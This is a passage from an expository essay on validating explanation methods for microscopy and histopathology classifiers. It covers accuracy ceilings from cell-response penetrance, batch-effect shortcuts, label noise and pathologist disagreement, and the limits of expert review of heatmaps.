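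They also reduced the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one entry in the grid. In their initial network, DenseNet-121, the receptive field was larger than the whole image, so a match at one position could reflect something anywhere in the image. In VGG-11 it was 150 by 150 pixels, small enough for a prototype to represent a local texture.

Lastly, they fixed the weights of the final layer so that each prototype counted +1 towards its own class and −0.5 towards the other. When the network learned these weights itself, only a few prototypes resembled the cells. Fixing the weights produced a greater variety of useful prototypes.

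| Version | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, no outlines | 0.7893 (training images) |
| DenseNet-121, with outlines | 0.8393 (test images) |
| VGG-11, with outlines | 0.7751 (test images) |
| Fixed final weights | 0.8975 |

These figures are hard to compare because the first comes from the training images and the paper does not state which of the two networks produced the last. Fixing the weights improved accuracy by almost six points over the best earlier version, which is surprising because a network that learns its weights could have arrived at the same ones. The restriction may have reduced overfitting, but with only one figure per version, the gain could also be a chance difference between training runs.

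The team interpreted each prototype by finding the 20 training images that matched it best and joining the matching pieces into a mosaic. The mosaic for untreated cells had a fairly uniform texture with faint actin filaments, while the one for treated cells had more contrast and looked granular. The team concludes that TNF-α changed the organisation of the actin, which could be linked to a disruption of the barrier. This fits what biologists know about TNF-α, but the positive control was lenient. The established effect of TNF-α is on the junctions between cells, which does not determine the texture inside them, so many other textures would have fitted just as well.

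The background prototype also may not have been a mistake. If the empty areas were brighter in some wells than in others, the network may have learned a shortcut. But TNF-α disturbs the junctions between cells, so wider gaps could be part of its effect. A prototype network can also use empty space as evidence that something is missing. *ProteinPNet* (2025), which applies such a network to maps of proteins in tissue, found this on synthetic images where one class lacked the other's defining pattern. Finally, if nearly every image contained some background, the prototype may have been harmless because it would have raised the scores of treated and untreated cells equally.

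Comparing how strongly the prototype responded to each population would have shown whether it was harmless, and the team made this comparison for other prototypes. The outlines make the explanation more plausible by ensuring that every prototype comes from inside a cell, whatever the reason for the original match, but they don't show whether the original prototype was harmless. As next steps, the paper suggests improving the outlines and using the stained nuclei. There appears to be no later version by the group, or any version that adds tissue samples.

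### How well a perfect detector would score

A network trained on population labels can be too accurate. Suppose that a share $r$ of the treated cells respond visibly, that no untreated cell looks affected, and that the test set contains equal numbers of both. A perfect detector of affected cells would classify all the untreated cells correctly, but only the share $r$ of the treated ones:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

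If $r = 0.6$, the detector gets 100 of 100 untreated cells and 60 of 100 treated cells right, for an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 treated cells look healthy but are labelled as treated, so they count as errors. A network that scores 0.90 on these cells has done better than a perfect detector would. It may have recognised the wells by something unrelated to the treatment, such as their brightness, or some of the 40 cells may have responded in a way that the estimate of $r$ missed.

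Rearranging the formula gives $2A - 1$ as the smallest share of responders compatible with an accuracy $A$. If the classes were balanced and the network used no shortcut, the accuracy of 0.8975 that Blanchard and colleagues report would require at least 80% of the treated cells to have responded visibly. The VGG-11 version would require only 55%. Either is possible at this dose, but the team could not check, because counting the responders requires knowing what an affected cell looks like, which the network was supposed to reveal. The share $r$ is normally unknown for this reason.

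The ceiling also depends on the assumptions. If a share $q$ of the untreated cells look affected, it falls to $(1 + r - q)/2$, so $q = 0.1$ lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75. If $q = 0$ but untreated cells make up 70% of the test set, the same detector scores $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$. The formula applies only to a classifier that judges one cell at a time. An image of five treated cells that respond independently has a 99% chance of containing at least one responder ($1 - 0.4^5$), so a classifier of such images could exceed 0.99 without using a shortcut.

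When experts already know what to look for, they can estimate $r$ by eye. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) studied cells in which CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, had disabled genes that help neighbouring cells stick together. Affected cells are small, round and isolated, while cells that escape the editing stay flat and extend towards their neighbours. An expert judged 93 of 124 cells in five images to be affected, which gives $r = 0.75$ and a ceiling of about 0.88 for a single-cell classifier. The share ranged from 63% to 85% across the images, and the average may not be typical because the team selected them.

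Geneticists call the share of cells that show a mutation's effect its penetrance. *Systematic genetics and single‐cell imaging reveal widespread morphological pleiotropy and cell‐to‐cell variability* measured it on a much larger scale, with a neural network that classified individual cells and could detect even a small fraction of abnormal ones. This helps when researchers have already described the abnormality. For a compound with unknown effects, the limit that penetrance places on accuracy is mainly a reason to be suspicious of very high scores. A score below the limit doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a network could miss many cells that did respond and use a shortcut to make up the difference.

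### Differences that the treatment did not cause

The shortcuts in these experiments are mostly batch effects, differences between groups of images caused by how people prepared and photographed the cells. *CellFlux* (2025) lists microscope settings, staining procedures, reagents, temperature and humidity among the causes. The effects can occur at every level of an experiment. A microscope usually takes several photographs of each well, a plate holds many wells, and a batch is the set of plates photographed on the same day. According to *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (2025), the differences are generally larger between batches or laboratories than between wells on the same plate.

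Donhauser and colleagues measured how much of this information a network retains. They used a large model trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabeled microscope images. They averaged its internal representation over each well and trained linear probes on the averages. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a representation contains some piece of information.

| What the probe had to identify | Number of classes | Accuracy |
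|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% |
| Functional group of the disabled gene | 39 | 32.1% |

Random guessing would identify the batch 0.4% of the time. The siRNA result is also far above chance. That task is harder because siRNA only partly silences some genes and also affects others, whereas the five CRISPR edits have strong and consistent effects. For every task except batch identification, the team trained and tested the probes on different experiments, so recognising a batch could not help.

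The 87.8% shows that the representation contains information about the batch. A classifier built on it won't necessarily use that information, but doing so would help it predict the treatment if the batches coincide with the treatments. *Evaluating the utility of brightfield image data for mechanism of action prediction* tested classifiers that predict how a drug works. The untreated cells were the only class present on all 18 plates, and the drugs were spread unevenly across the plates. The paper warns that networks may exploit plate differences that correlate with the biology, even when people can barely see them.

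*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) examines a collection of images of 35 cell lines on 1,457 plates. Each plate contains only one cell line, so the plate identifies the cell line almost perfectly. Training the network to ignore the plate, the obvious remedy for a batch effect, would therefore also train it to ignore the cell line. The same problem would arise if all the treated wells were on one plate and all the untreated wells on another. A faithful explanation could then show that the network relied on, say, brighter actin, but nobody could tell from the images whether the drug or the plate had made the actin brighter.

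Such a dataset is therefore "controlled" in the sense that the experimenter decided which cells received the treatment, but the groups may also differ in other ways. Even adding liquid can make them differ, so drug screens usually compare treated wells with wells that receive only the solvent, often DMSO.

### Recovering known effects

Despite these problems, a positive control can expose a tool that does not work. In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) used two drugs with known effects to test a method that produces counterfactual images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and the method adds the classifier's output to this list. An image generator learns to redraw the image from the list so that the classifier gives the same output. The method then finds directions in which to change the list, each of which alters the image differently. It keeps those that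 change the classifier's output by more than a set threshold on average.

The first drug, latrunculin B, prevents actin filaments from forming and is toxic to cells. The team compared breast cancer cells that had received the highest of eight doses with untreated cells. When DiffEx edited images of untreated cells to look treated, one direction removed most of the cells and another removed most of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. A third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the actin stain. Almost any drug that kills cells would be expected to cause the first two changes, so the dimmer actin is the most specific sign that the method found this drug's effect.

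The second drug, nocodazole, has a subtler effect: it scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure that sorts and packages proteins. DiffEx dispersed the Golgi apparatus when it edited untreated cells to look treated, and gathered it together when it edited treated cells to look untreated. The team also measured the area of the Golgi apparatus in real images and found a difference between the groups. However, the text gives the larger area to the untreated cells, while the figure's caption gives it to the treated ones. The caption makes more sense, since both attribute the larger area to scattering. The dataset description also lists stains for DNA and for tubulin, the protein that nocodazole attacks directly, but none for the Golgi apparatus. If the description is right, the edits may show a change in the tubulin instead.

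A rival method, which derives its directions from a single image, found no explanation for either drug. The positive control shows that the method missed something, since the classifiers were 100% accurate for latrunculin B and 95% accurate for nocodazole on images redrawn by DiffEx's generator.

DiffEx's success is harder to interpret. The generator was trained on both groups of cells and has learned which features occur together. Suppose the drug dims the actin and the treated wells also happen to have a darker background. A direction that changes both will change the classifier's output even if the classifier uses only the background, and a biologist will recognise the actin and conclude that the explanation is right. The edits for latrunculin B were also far from minimal. The edited images scored 0.22 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.69 for nocodazole.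 Larger edits make it harder to tell which part affected the classifier's output.

Donhauser and colleagues used genes of known function in much the same way. They broke down the large model's internal representation into sparse features, so that each image is approximately a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 8,192:

$$x \approx \sum_m z_m W_m$$

Here $W_m$ is a direction and $z_m$ is how strongly it is present. In any one image, $z_m$ is zero for most directions. Before learning the dictionary, they rescaled the data to give less weight to variation that also occurs in untreated cells. A heatmap shows how well each small patch of an image aligns with one direction.

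Some heatmaps matched the biology closely. When a gene that maintains the shape of mitochondria was disabled, the patches that aligned best had enlarged mitochondria. For the genes that help cells stick together, the heatmaps were bright on all 93 cells that the expert considered affected and dark on 27 of the 31 considered unaffected. The model had received no labels for individual cells, so this is good evidence that its features can separate responders from non-responders. However, the evidence comes from five selected images, and a particular classifier may not use these features.

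Other heatmaps, for genes that control cell size and division, highlighted the empty areas. The team suggests that the feature responds to a lack of cells. Disabling the genes for cell adhesion also exposes more background, because untreated cells grow more densely. A tool that hid the background to make its explanations look more biological would remove a real effect of these edits. But the dictionary also contained features for light leaks, which are faults in the photography, and both kinds of feature can look like a bright patch with no cells in it.

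### Replicate plates, untreated pairs and dose series

Experimenters can separate a drug's effect from a batch effect by repeating the same treatments on several plates and keeping whole plates back for testing. Blanchard and colleagues describe putting half of the images in the training set and half in the test set, but they do not mention keeping wells apart. They cut images of 650 by 650 pixels from photographs of about 20,000 by 20,000, so one photograph could yield 900 images and four could supply the entire dataset. If images from the same well ended up in both sets, a network could score highly on the test images by memorising the look of each well.

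Repeating the experiment helps less if every plate has the same layout. Wells near the edge often have different growing conditions from those in the middle, so if a treatment is always at the edge, a model can use the same shortcut on every plate. *A versatile information retrieval framework for evaluating profile strength and similarity* measured the size of such effects by testing how often cells with the same genetic edit could be identified as replicates from their measurements. On average, 28% were identified when the replicates were on different plates and in different positions, 46% when they shared a position, and 44% when they shared a plate. Without batch effects, the three figures should have been similar.

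*MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark of methods for describing cell images, found that in one dataset all the models did much worse when the replicates had different plate layouts. This did not happen in another dataset, so the size of the problem has to be checked for each dataset.

Untreated wells make such a check possible. *A statistical framework for high-content phenotypic profiling using cellular feature distributions* recommends placing them in every row and column, so that position effects show up as a pattern across the plate. Untreated wells can also serve as a baseline. In *Image-based cell profiling enhancement via data cleaning methods*, the researchers subtracted the median of each plate's untreated wells from every measurement and divided the result by the spread of those wells. This corrects for a plate that is brighter overall, but other differences between plates can remain.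 The retrieval study standardised each plate separately and still found replicates of one lung cancer line 38% of the time on the same plate and 13% on different plates.

A more direct test for an explanation tool is to compare untreated cells with other untreated cells. *Uncertainty-aware quantitative analysis of high-throughput live cell migration data* reports that cells given only solvent moved at 0.60 to 0.66 micrometres per minute in one experiment and at 0.72 to 0.80 in another. A classifier trained on treated cells from the first experiment and untreated cells from the second could use this difference in speed to tell them apart, even if the drug did nothing.

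A classifier trained to distinguish two groups of untreated wells should get about half of the answers right on new images from those wells. If it does better, it has found a difference between the wells, and the explanation tool can show what that difference looks like. If the tool then reports the same feature when comparing treated with untreated cells, that feature is suspect. One pair of wells could be unusual, so it is better to test many pairs and see whether the real treatment stands out from them. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) describes a related check, in which a simple classifier predicts which of 34 wells a cell came from. The paper does not treat a poor score as proof that the representation is free of well effects.

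A dose series adds a prediction that a shortcut will usually fail to match. As the dose falls, fewer cells respond, which lowers the ceiling on single-cell accuracy. If the share of responders drops from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.2, the ceiling drops from 0.95 to 0.80 to 0.60. At a dose too low to have any effect, accuracy should be no better than chance. A classifier that still does well there is probably recognising the wells, and experimenters can see this without knowing $r$ at any dose. The feature that an explanation highlights should also weaken as the dose falls. High doses can complicate the test by killing cells, which produces an entirely different picture. If the doses run in order across the plate, a gradual change in lighting could also imitate a response to the drug.

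Public data already allow some of these comparisons. One large collection has images from 12 sources, and most of its plates contain eight positive-control compounds, each in four wells. A tool that explained the same compound differently for each source would be hard to trust, unless the classifiers had learned different things.

### Tissue from dosed animals

In animal experiments, the experimenter still controls the treatment but studies a whole organ instead of a layer of identical cells. Pathologists examine slides of the organs for damage. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023) proposes a way to explain models trained on such slides. Because of time constraints and regulatory requirements, pathologists rarely outline individual lesions and instead label whole slides with their diagnoses. A model trained on these labels can rank slides by how likely they are to contain a particular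 lesion.

The dose would be a more certain label than the diagnosis, but it raises the same problem as in culture, since an animal can receive a toxic compound and still have healthy organs, and an untreated animal can have a lesion. The diagnosis matches what is visible on the slide more closely, but it depends on a pathologist's judgement, and other pathologists may disagree.

It also makes the expected explanation clearer than it is in cell culture, because a pathologist who can recognise a lesion can outline it on a few slides to compare with a heatmap. A heatmap that extends beyond the outline may still be correct, since the network may compare the lesion with the healthy tissue next to it, as it might compare a brightened patch with the rest of a photograph.

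## What a clinical label does and does not settle

Experimenters don't decide which patients fall ill, so a hospital slide comes with a clinical label instead of a record of treated wells. The label may be a pathologist's judgement of the tissue, a laboratory test result or a record of what later happened to the patient. A network can be trained on any of these, but they differ in how much they reveal about the right explanation.

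### Judgements, test results and outcomes

Pathologists can see the evidence for some labels, such as the loss of normal gland structure that determines a Gleason grade in prostate cancer, or the dividing cells in a mitotic count. They can mark where that evidence is, which makes it possible to compare a heatmap with their marks. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues made this comparison for skin, breast and lung tumours in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020). A pathologist marked nearly 8,500 cells, and the team measured how well the heatmap values separated cancer cells from everything else. The heatmaps clearly beat random ones. However, the score is only fair if a good model uses every cancer cell, and a few might be enough. The pathologist also left out ambiguous cells, so the test covers only the clear ones.

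A laboratory label describes something that the pathologist cannot see directly. For example, a tumour has microsatellite instability (MSI) if it has accumulated errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA because its repair system has failed. Doctors use this result to choose patients for immunotherapy. *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging* reports that, of ten visible features previously linked to MSI, only three proved predictive when tested: immune cells inside the tumour, mucus-producing cancer cells and an absence of dead debris in the glands. A heatmap that highlights these features agrees with current knowledge, but one that highlights something else could be wrong or show a new sign of MSI.

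Even the outline of the tumour is a poor reference for MSI. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (Popa, Șiancu and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which tissue outside the tumour also carried a measurable signal. For some other molecular labels, there may be little to see. *Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation for Deployable Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that inspecting highlighted regions can support a hypothesis about the tissue but cannot establish what its molecules are doing.

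A correct laboratory label also does not show which features a network used to predict it. Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in colorectal tumours that have MSI, so a network can predict the mutation from the immune cells that accompany MSI. Popa and colleagues point out that such a network would fail on tumours with only the mutation or only MSI. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, reports such dependencies across several cancers. According to a University of Warwick summary of this work, which used more than 8,000 patient samples, networks predicted some molecular labels with just over 80% accuracy, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%. Accuracy fell substantially within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

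Survival is linked even less directly to the tissue, because it also depends on treatment, age and other illnesses. Suppose 100 patients have tissue that looks the same, and each has a 30% risk of relapse. About 30 will relapse, but no model can tell from the slides which ones, and no region of a slide explains why one patient relapsed and another did not. Even accurate labels therefore can't settle whether the heatmap for any one patient is right. Researchers can test the highlighted feature only across many patients, as they did with tumour cells near fat.

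### How often pathologists agree

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of a panel of three specialists. The specialists independently diagnosed 240 biopsies, using one slide per biopsy, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. Each of the 115 pathologists diagnosed 60 of the cases without seeing anyone else's answers. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the reference.

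| Reference diagnosis | Participants who agreed | Specialists' first diagnoses that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The specialists' first diagnoses were unanimous in only 75% of cases. Agreement is probably better in everyday practice, because the team deliberately included many difficult cases and participants could not order more stains or ask a colleague. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies. Error rates in such studies depend heavily on how the cases are chosen. In a review cited by *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, pathologists mistook at most 3.2% of benign lesions for DCIS in studies with consecutive, random or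 stratified samples, but up to 34% in studies of cases sent for a second opinion.

The specialists were not necessarily right when the participants disagreed with them. Elmore and colleagues note that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses do. In 17 cases, the specialists first disagreed and then settled on a diagnosis other than the participants' most common one. However, replacing the reference diagnosis in these cases, or leaving the cases out, hardly changed the overall agreement.

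Labels for single cells can be even less reproducible. In *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?*, Bertram, Veta and colleagues (2020) relabelled the mitotic figures in breast cancer images from TUPAC16, a public competition. For both the original and the new set of labels, two pathologists judged the cells and a further review resolved their differences. The new team also used an algorithm to suggest cells that the pathologists might have missed, which added about 100 mitotic figures. In the training images, 2,312 cells were labelled as mitotic figures in at least one set, but only 1,239 (54%) were in both.

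The team then trained the same type of detector on each set of labels and measured each detector's F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the mitotic figures and raises few false alarms. On the same test images, the detector trained on the new labels scored 0.735 against the new labels and 0.555 against the original ones. A detector trained and tested on the original labels scored 0.549. The new labels are probably more consistent, but not necessarily more correct, because a network can also learn a consistent mistake.

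### Recording disagreement with soft labels

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that includes the reasons for a grade as well as the grade itself. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries annotated 1,015 images of small tissue samples. Of these pathologists, 47 marked the features that justified a Gleason pattern, such as poorly formed glands, with three working on each image.

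The three pathologists agreed less as the labels became more detailed. All three gave the same Gleason pattern to 61% of the tissue's pixels, the same feature to 45% and the same finer subtype of feature to 30%. For the four features with the least agreement, 88% to 95% of the annotated pixels had a mark from only one pathologist. The pathologists had also seen an earlier grade for each image, which may have made their answers more alike. The lower agreement on features is a problem for checking explanations, because a tool that names features has to be checked against feature labels.

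Datasets often keep only the majority vote (a "hard label"). Mittmann and colleagues instead trained their network on soft labels, which preserve how the votes were split. If two pathologists mark a pixel as poorly formed glands and the third marks it as something else, the hard label is simply "poorly formed glands", while the soft label is 2/3 for the first answer and 1/3 for the second. A common way to train on soft labels is to minimise the cross-entropy

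$$L = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of votes for answer $c$ and $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives it. In this example, a network that answers 2/3 and 1/3 has a loss of 0.64, while one that answers 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.54. Training therefore discourages the network from being more certain than the experts were.

Soft labels helped most where the pathologists disagreed most. The team trained networks on the features with this loss, then converted the networks' predictions to Gleason patterns. The average overlap with the pathologists' annotations, where 1 is perfect, was 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with hard labels. When the team trained networks directly on the Gleason patterns, on which the pathologists mostly agreed, the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

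With only three votes, a soft label is a rough estimate of expert opinion. It also doesn't show why the experts disagreed.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are due to mistakes that a second look can correct. In one biopsy in the study by Elmore and colleagues, two of the three specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, which the panel confirmed when it met. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (2024) reports missing annotations in Camelyon, a widely used collection of lymph-node slides.

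In other cases, the slide does not contain enough information. A cell may be cut in a way that hides what it is, as with some of the cells that Hägele and colleagues left out. Experts can then reasonably disagree, and only more tissue or another test could settle the matter.

Even complete information would not settle a disagreement about a category with no sharp boundary. Elmore and colleagues describe breast lesions as a continuum from benign to malignant, on which pathologists impose dividing lines. When 27 participants examined a biopsy with a reference diagnosis of atypia, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine specialists graded slides from 425 women as low, intermediate or high. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adjusting for differences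 between national guidelines raised it only to 0.53.

Laboratory labels can have the same problem. The dataset in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* labels an ovarian cancer positive if at least 30% of its genome is altered. Two tumours at 29% and 31% get opposite labels, though they may look alike under a microscope. It is reasonable for a model to rely on the same features in both, even if its prediction for one of them doesn't match the label.

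These causes can be hard to tell apart without a review. *Heterogeneity of Mismatch Repair Status and Microsatellite Instability* compared 117 metastases with the original colorectal tumours, which all had MSI or the repair defect behind it. Four metastases appeared to lack both. Experts reviewed them and attributed two of the results to human or technical errors. A third sample contained too few tumour cells to confirm the result, and the fourth metastasis did differ from its original tumour.

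### From a slide's label to its regions

Even a correct label for a slide may not establish what any region of it should contribute. The classical rule in multiple instance learning is that a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is:

$$y = \max_k y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule suits the search for cancer in a lymph node, because one patch with cancer cells is enough for a diagnosis. If the node is negative, every patch must be negative, so a heatmap that marks cancer anywhere on the slide is wrong about the tissue. If the node is positive, we can't tell from the label which patches contain cancer or how many do. In a slide with 10,000 patches, of which 200 contain cancer, giving every patch the slide's label would mislabel 98% of them.

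Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue in *xMIL* that this rule does not fit most tasks in pathology. A single patch may be ambiguous, because some benign and malignant growths can be told apart only by their larger structure. When predicting survival, a strong immune response may also suggest a better outcome and an aggressive tumour pattern a worse one, and labelling each patch 0 or 1 cannot express this difference.

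Whether an item is evidence for a label can also depend on what else is in the set, as the team shows with handwritten digits. In one task, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A 2 is evidence for a positive label if the set also contains a 1 or a 3 and is otherwise irrelevant, so no fixed label for the 2 could be correct in every set.

The team therefore replaces patch labels with evidence scores, which can be positive, negative or zero and can depend on the other patches. They know the right scores for the digit tasks. In another digit task, some digits count for a positive label and others against it. Attention weights, which cannot be negative, identified the two groups barely better than random scores (0.45 compared with 0.42, where 1 is perfect).

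For real tissue, the right explanation score for each patch of a slide is unknown. Hense and colleagues examined a slide of a head and neck tumour that their model had wrongly classified as negative for the virus HPV. Their explanation tool traces the model's output back through its layers and gives each patch a signed score. The scores showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border, where a pathologist found a high density of immune cells, and stronger evidence against HPV inside the tumour. When the model processed each patch alone, its output was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every patch, although its output for the whole slide was close to 0. The positive label shows that the model's classification was wrong, but not which patches it got wrong or whether the tool's scores correctly explain its output.

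### When one label in ten is wrong

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 slides, half of them with cancer, and that a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model will disagree with all 100 wrong labels, so its measured accuracy will be 90%. If $a$ is a model's true accuracy, $e$ is the share of wrong labels, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

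The second term covers slides on which the model and the label are both wrong, so that they agree.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent errors | Apparent errors caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 86% | 140 | 95 |
| 90% | 82% | 180 | 90 |
| 70% | 66% | 340 | 70 |

The better the model, the more likely it is that an apparent error is really an error in the label. For the model with a true accuracy of 95%, 95 of the 140 apparent errors, or about two-thirds, are label errors. In some of these cases, a heatmap may highlight cancer that the pathologist missed. In others, the label is positive but the slide contains no cancer, so no heatmap could highlight the expected evidence. Someone who trusted the labels would blame the model or the explanation tool in both kinds of case.

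Wrong labels distort a model's measured detection rate more when a condition is rare. Popa and colleagues report that 4% to 5% of metastatic colorectal cancers have the repair defect behind MSI. If 50 of 1,000 tumours are truly positive and 10% of labels are wrong, 45 true positives keep their label and 95 negative tumours are wrongly labelled positive. A perfect model would then identify only 45 of the 140 tumours labelled positive, for a measured detection rate of 32%. If only 1% of labels were wrong, the measured rate would still be only 84%.

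Such errors occur. *Immune-Checkpoint Inhibitors (ICIs) in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer (mCRC) Patients beyond Microsatellite Instability* describes 38 patients who received immunotherapy, which doctors recommend for tumours with MSI or the repair defect. The treatment failed from the start in five of them, and retesting showed that three of the five had neither condition. A model that had classified these three tumours correctly from their slides would have been marked wrong on all three. Laboratories also use different tests, some looking for missing repair proteins and others for errors in the DNA, and the results occasionally differ. Popa and colleagues warn that a model trained on results from one test may therefore appear to fail when evaluated against the other.

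The formula no longer holds if the model has learned the labels' mistakes. Random errors in the labels lower a good model's measured accuracy, but a model can learn to reproduce systematic ones. If the pathologists who labelled both the training and the test slides tended to miss small metastases, for example, a network could learn to ignore them too. Its measured accuracy might then be 100% when its true accuracy is only 90%.

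Experts could review every slide on which the model and the label disagree. In the example with a true accuracy of 95%, a flawless review of all 140 such slides would correct 95 labels and raise the measured accuracy to 95.5%. This is slightly too high because the five slides on which both are wrong are not reviewed. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the slides on which the model and the label agree, without being told whether they agree on any given slide.

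### Labels defined by appearance

One reply to these doubts is that some labels, including many cancer subtypes, are defined by how the tissue looks. A careful expert who applies such a definition is not guessing at something a laboratory could measure better. The features in the definition are then close to the data ground truth, and an expert can point to them on the slide.

The reply is strongest for categories that experts recognise reliably, such as invasive breast cancer. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, 96% of participants' diagnoses of invasive cancer matched the reference diagnosis. Networks also tend to do better on such labels. Hense and colleagues trained networks to tell two types of lung cancer apart, and these ranked a random slide of one type above a random slide of the other at least 95% of the time. For detecting mutations in the gene TP53, the figure was 71% to 75%.

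Pathologists can disagree about a label even when its definition is based on appearance. The Gleason scale depends entirely on what the tissue looks like, yet in the study by Mittmann and colleagues, agreement on which patterns an image contained ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 between groups of three pathologists, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some subtypes also depend on more than their appearance in a routine stain. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites 86.9% agreement on lobular breast cancers, but the pathologists in the cited work also used a stain for the protein E-cadherin.

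Pathologists identify mitotic figures by appearance, but whether a cell is dividing is a fact about the cell. Bertram and colleagues mention a stain for a protein that marks dividing cells, which could provide labels that depend less on expert judgement.

Even when the definition is clear and the experts agree, a network may rely on something else that usually differs between the subtypes, such as the surrounding tissue, as the cow classifier relied on the meadow.

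## What a histopathologist's review of an explanation can show

A clinical label rarely determines which features of a slide a model should use, so developers often show the explanation to a histopathologist and ask whether it makes sense. The argument for relying on the histopathologist's answer has three premises.

1. The expert knows which features of the tissue bear on the label.
2. The explanation displays features clearly enough for the expert to recognise them.
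3. The expert recognises the relevant features in the explanation and approves it.

The conclusion that the model uses the right features follows only if the explanation is also faithful. If a tool highlights nuclei regardless of what the network has learned, a pathologist who expects nuclei to matter will approve its heatmaps even for a network that ignores nuclei. Approval therefore measures the explanation's plausibility. The first two premises are also less certain than they seem.

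### What experts know and where they differ

Oliveira and colleagues, who tested explanation tools on artificial brain lesions, argue against using expert annotations as a standard. People often apply machine learning in medicine because they hope to find relationships that experts do not know or cannot see. An expert may leave such a feature unmarked, so a tool that correctly highlights it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Experts may also mark a feature that merely accompanies the disease, or one that seemed relevant only because earlier studies were small, and a tool that correctly leaves it out will seem to have missed something. Medical doctrine also changes. For example, researchers are now questioning whether the protein plaques long associated with dementia cause it.

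The expert and the model can also make the same mistake. Suppose that one type of tumour mostly affects older patients, whose tissue contains more fat. Pathologists might come to associate fat with that tumour, and so might a network trained on the same hospital's slides. A pathologist would then approve a heatmap that highlights the fat, although the fat reflects the patients' age. Oliveira and colleagues accept annotated real images as a useful complement to artificial ones, but not as a replacement. Their objection is weaker when appearance defines the class, because the expert then knows the definition.

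Experts also disagree about which features matter most. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores 20 patches of a slide for named concepts, such as "enlarged nuclei", and adds up the weighted scores to make a prediction. The team gave three pathologists the prediction and the 20 patches for each of ten lymph-node slides from the Camelyon16 collection and ten prostate biopsies from the PANDA collection. The pathologists chose the five most important concepts for each slide from the model's list, and the team calculated the share of these that were also in the model's top five.

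| Whose choices were compared | Camelyon16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Model and pathologist 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Model and pathologist 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Model and pathologist 3 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Pathologists with one another | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Five concepts picked at random | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the length of the lists. Camelyon16 has 13 concepts, so a random five will share an average of $5 \times 5/13 = 1.9$ concepts with any given five, a fraction of 0.38. The first pathologist therefore agreed with the model no more than a random choice would. On PANDA, the average over the three pathologists was 0.36, which is also the chance level.

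The second and third pathologists did agree with the model more than chance on Camelyon16. However, three of the model's five most common concepts on that dataset were also among the pathologists' five most common, so a model that named the same five concepts for every slide might have done about as well. On the other hand, the list of concepts may have understated agreement, because it contains both "enlarged nuclei" and "large nuclei", and a pathologist who chose one when the model chose the other would have counted as disagreeing.

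The agreement among the pathologists limits how well any model could match all of them. A model that exactly copied the first pathologist's choices on Camelyon16 would have scored only 0.60 against each of the other two.

### What an expert can read from an explanation

A heatmap shows only where to look, so the expert has to decide which feature there mattered to the model. This leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Sun and colleagues warn that people summarise importance scores in different ways, which makes this bias likely. Someone who knows that a model classified a white blood cell as an eosinophil will look for the granules that distinguish eosinophils, and will find them under almost any heatmap that covers the cell.

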